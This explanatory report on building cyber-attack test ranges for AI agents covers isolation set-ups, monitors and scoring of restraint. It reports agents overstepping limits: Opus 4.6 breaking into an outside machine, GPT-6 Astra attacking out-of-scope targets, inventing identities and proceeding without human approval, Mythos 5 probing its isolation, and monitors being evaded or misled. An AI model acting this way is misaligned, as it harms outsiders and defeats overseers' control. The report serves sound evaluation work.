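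A third monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. An agent's mistaken account of its situation can therefore mislead the monitor as well. Anthropic says its newer monitors, built to stop a run when a model probes its isolation or unexpectedly reaches the internet, catch these incidents reliably. They look for boundary crossings, which are easier to define than harmful attacks. But Anthropic developed them after the incidents, so new cases will be a better test.

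OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and monitoring of every full run among the company's changes. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to. These weaknesses in monitoring are another reason to put the main barrier in the network.

Agents also need a working way to end a run. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine.

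The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, making the model's task impossible. When Anthropic replayed that run and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model ended it every time within four turns of finding the target gone. Giving a model this option takes almost no effort and helps evaluators distinguish broken ranges from failed attacks.

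### What a test loses offline

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers look up documentation and download tools, and an agent that can't do so may get a score that understates its ability. Evaluators who block access can supply some of these resources themselves.

| Set-up | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No internet, with tools installed beforehand | Attacks on real software inside the range | The agent can't get a tool that the designers forgot |
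| A short list of approved sites, for reading only | Documentation and downloads | One wrong setting can open a way out |
| Stored copies of useful sites | Documentation and downloads, with no live connection | Copies go out of date and don't respond like live services |
| An internet simulated by software | The chance to see whether an agent attacks outsiders | Mistakes can reveal that it is simulated |
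| Open internet with live monitoring | Nearly everything a real attacker could use | The monitor may react too late |

A list of approved sites also has to limit what the agent can do on each one. AISI's agents reached real people through a code-sharing website. Posting on such a site can harm its users, while downloading a tool from it does not.

How much a test loses by keeping the agent offline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Installed tools were enough for the two models that solved Zero Energy, and being offline also stops an agent from looking up a published solution. The test loses more if the evaluator wants to know how an agent researches a target's staff or software suppliers, because that research relies mostly on public information.

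A simulated internet can cover part of this gap, but it needs far more detail than a simulated office. In one simulation, AISI had other language models produce the result of every command, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes spotted their mistakes. Language models also write the messages from simulated people, and Anthropic notes that the messages can read that way.

An offline range with a good set of installed tools is usually better for measuring attacking ability. A simulated internet is more useful for finding out what an agent does when it could go too far. Very few questions need the open internet, and a test that needs it could begin with a few runs that a person watches throughout.

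### Scoring restraint

A range can measure whether an agent stays within its task, just as it measures whether the agent reaches its objective. The designers add tempting simulated targets outside the agreed limits and count how often the agent attacks one.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation before the model's release. Gooding describes a set of difficult simulated challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available, though the agent could not reach any real network. The agent could attack simulated open-source projects unrelated to its assignment, for example by inventing identities to deceive their developers.

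| Instruction about internet access | Runs with out-of-scope attacks | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9.5–15.2% |
| Explicitly prohibited | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.4% |

The instruction reduced the rate by a factor of about 30, but even rare behavior becomes more likely to occur at least once as the number of runs grows. If each run independently had a 0.4 percent chance of an out-of-scope attack, a test of 122 runs would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one.

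AISI also examined runs chosen as more likely to lead to violations. The agent tried to ask for permission in 81 percent of them, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A scorer should therefore check whether a person agreed, since giving credit just for asking would miss these cases.

In a second fully simulated test, which AISI published on September 28, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

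According to Gooding, OpenAI reported the opposite trend in one of its own tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both AISI's and OpenAI's results can be correct, because an agent that respects a clearly stated limit may still attack outsiders when a hard task leaves the limit vague. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness. Counting attempts and completed attacks separately would show how much of the rise comes from ability.

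Anthropic built similar simulations after its incidents. In one, the agent could solve the exercise only by going outside the stated limits. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. In another, the agent had to probe the boundary of its environment to finish a programming task. Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

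Mythos 5.1's two results show that restraint in one situation is weak evidence of restraint in another. The absolute rates of bad behavior are hard to interpret because the program running the simulations tried to provoke it. Comparing models is more useful, although Anthropic is cautious about their exact order.

An evaluator could connect the company network to a simulated software supplier that the agent has no permission to attack, so that breaking into the supplier gives a second route to the payroll file. Two agents could then each make 100 attempts.

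| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains the payroll file by any route | 60% | 45% |
| Obtains it without attacking the supplier | 40% | 45% |
| Attacks the supplier, whether or not it gets the file | 35% | 2% |

The first row is the best guide to what a criminal could do with each agent, because a criminal would not mind attacking the supplier. The second and third rows matter more to a company that wants to use an agent to test its own defences. Agent A looks stronger if the evaluator reports only the first row, although a third of its successes came from attacking the supplier.

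The evaluator could then close the planted path, so that the agent can get the file only through the supplier. In that version, the agent should report that it can't complete the task, but a scorer that counts only captured files would record that as a failure.
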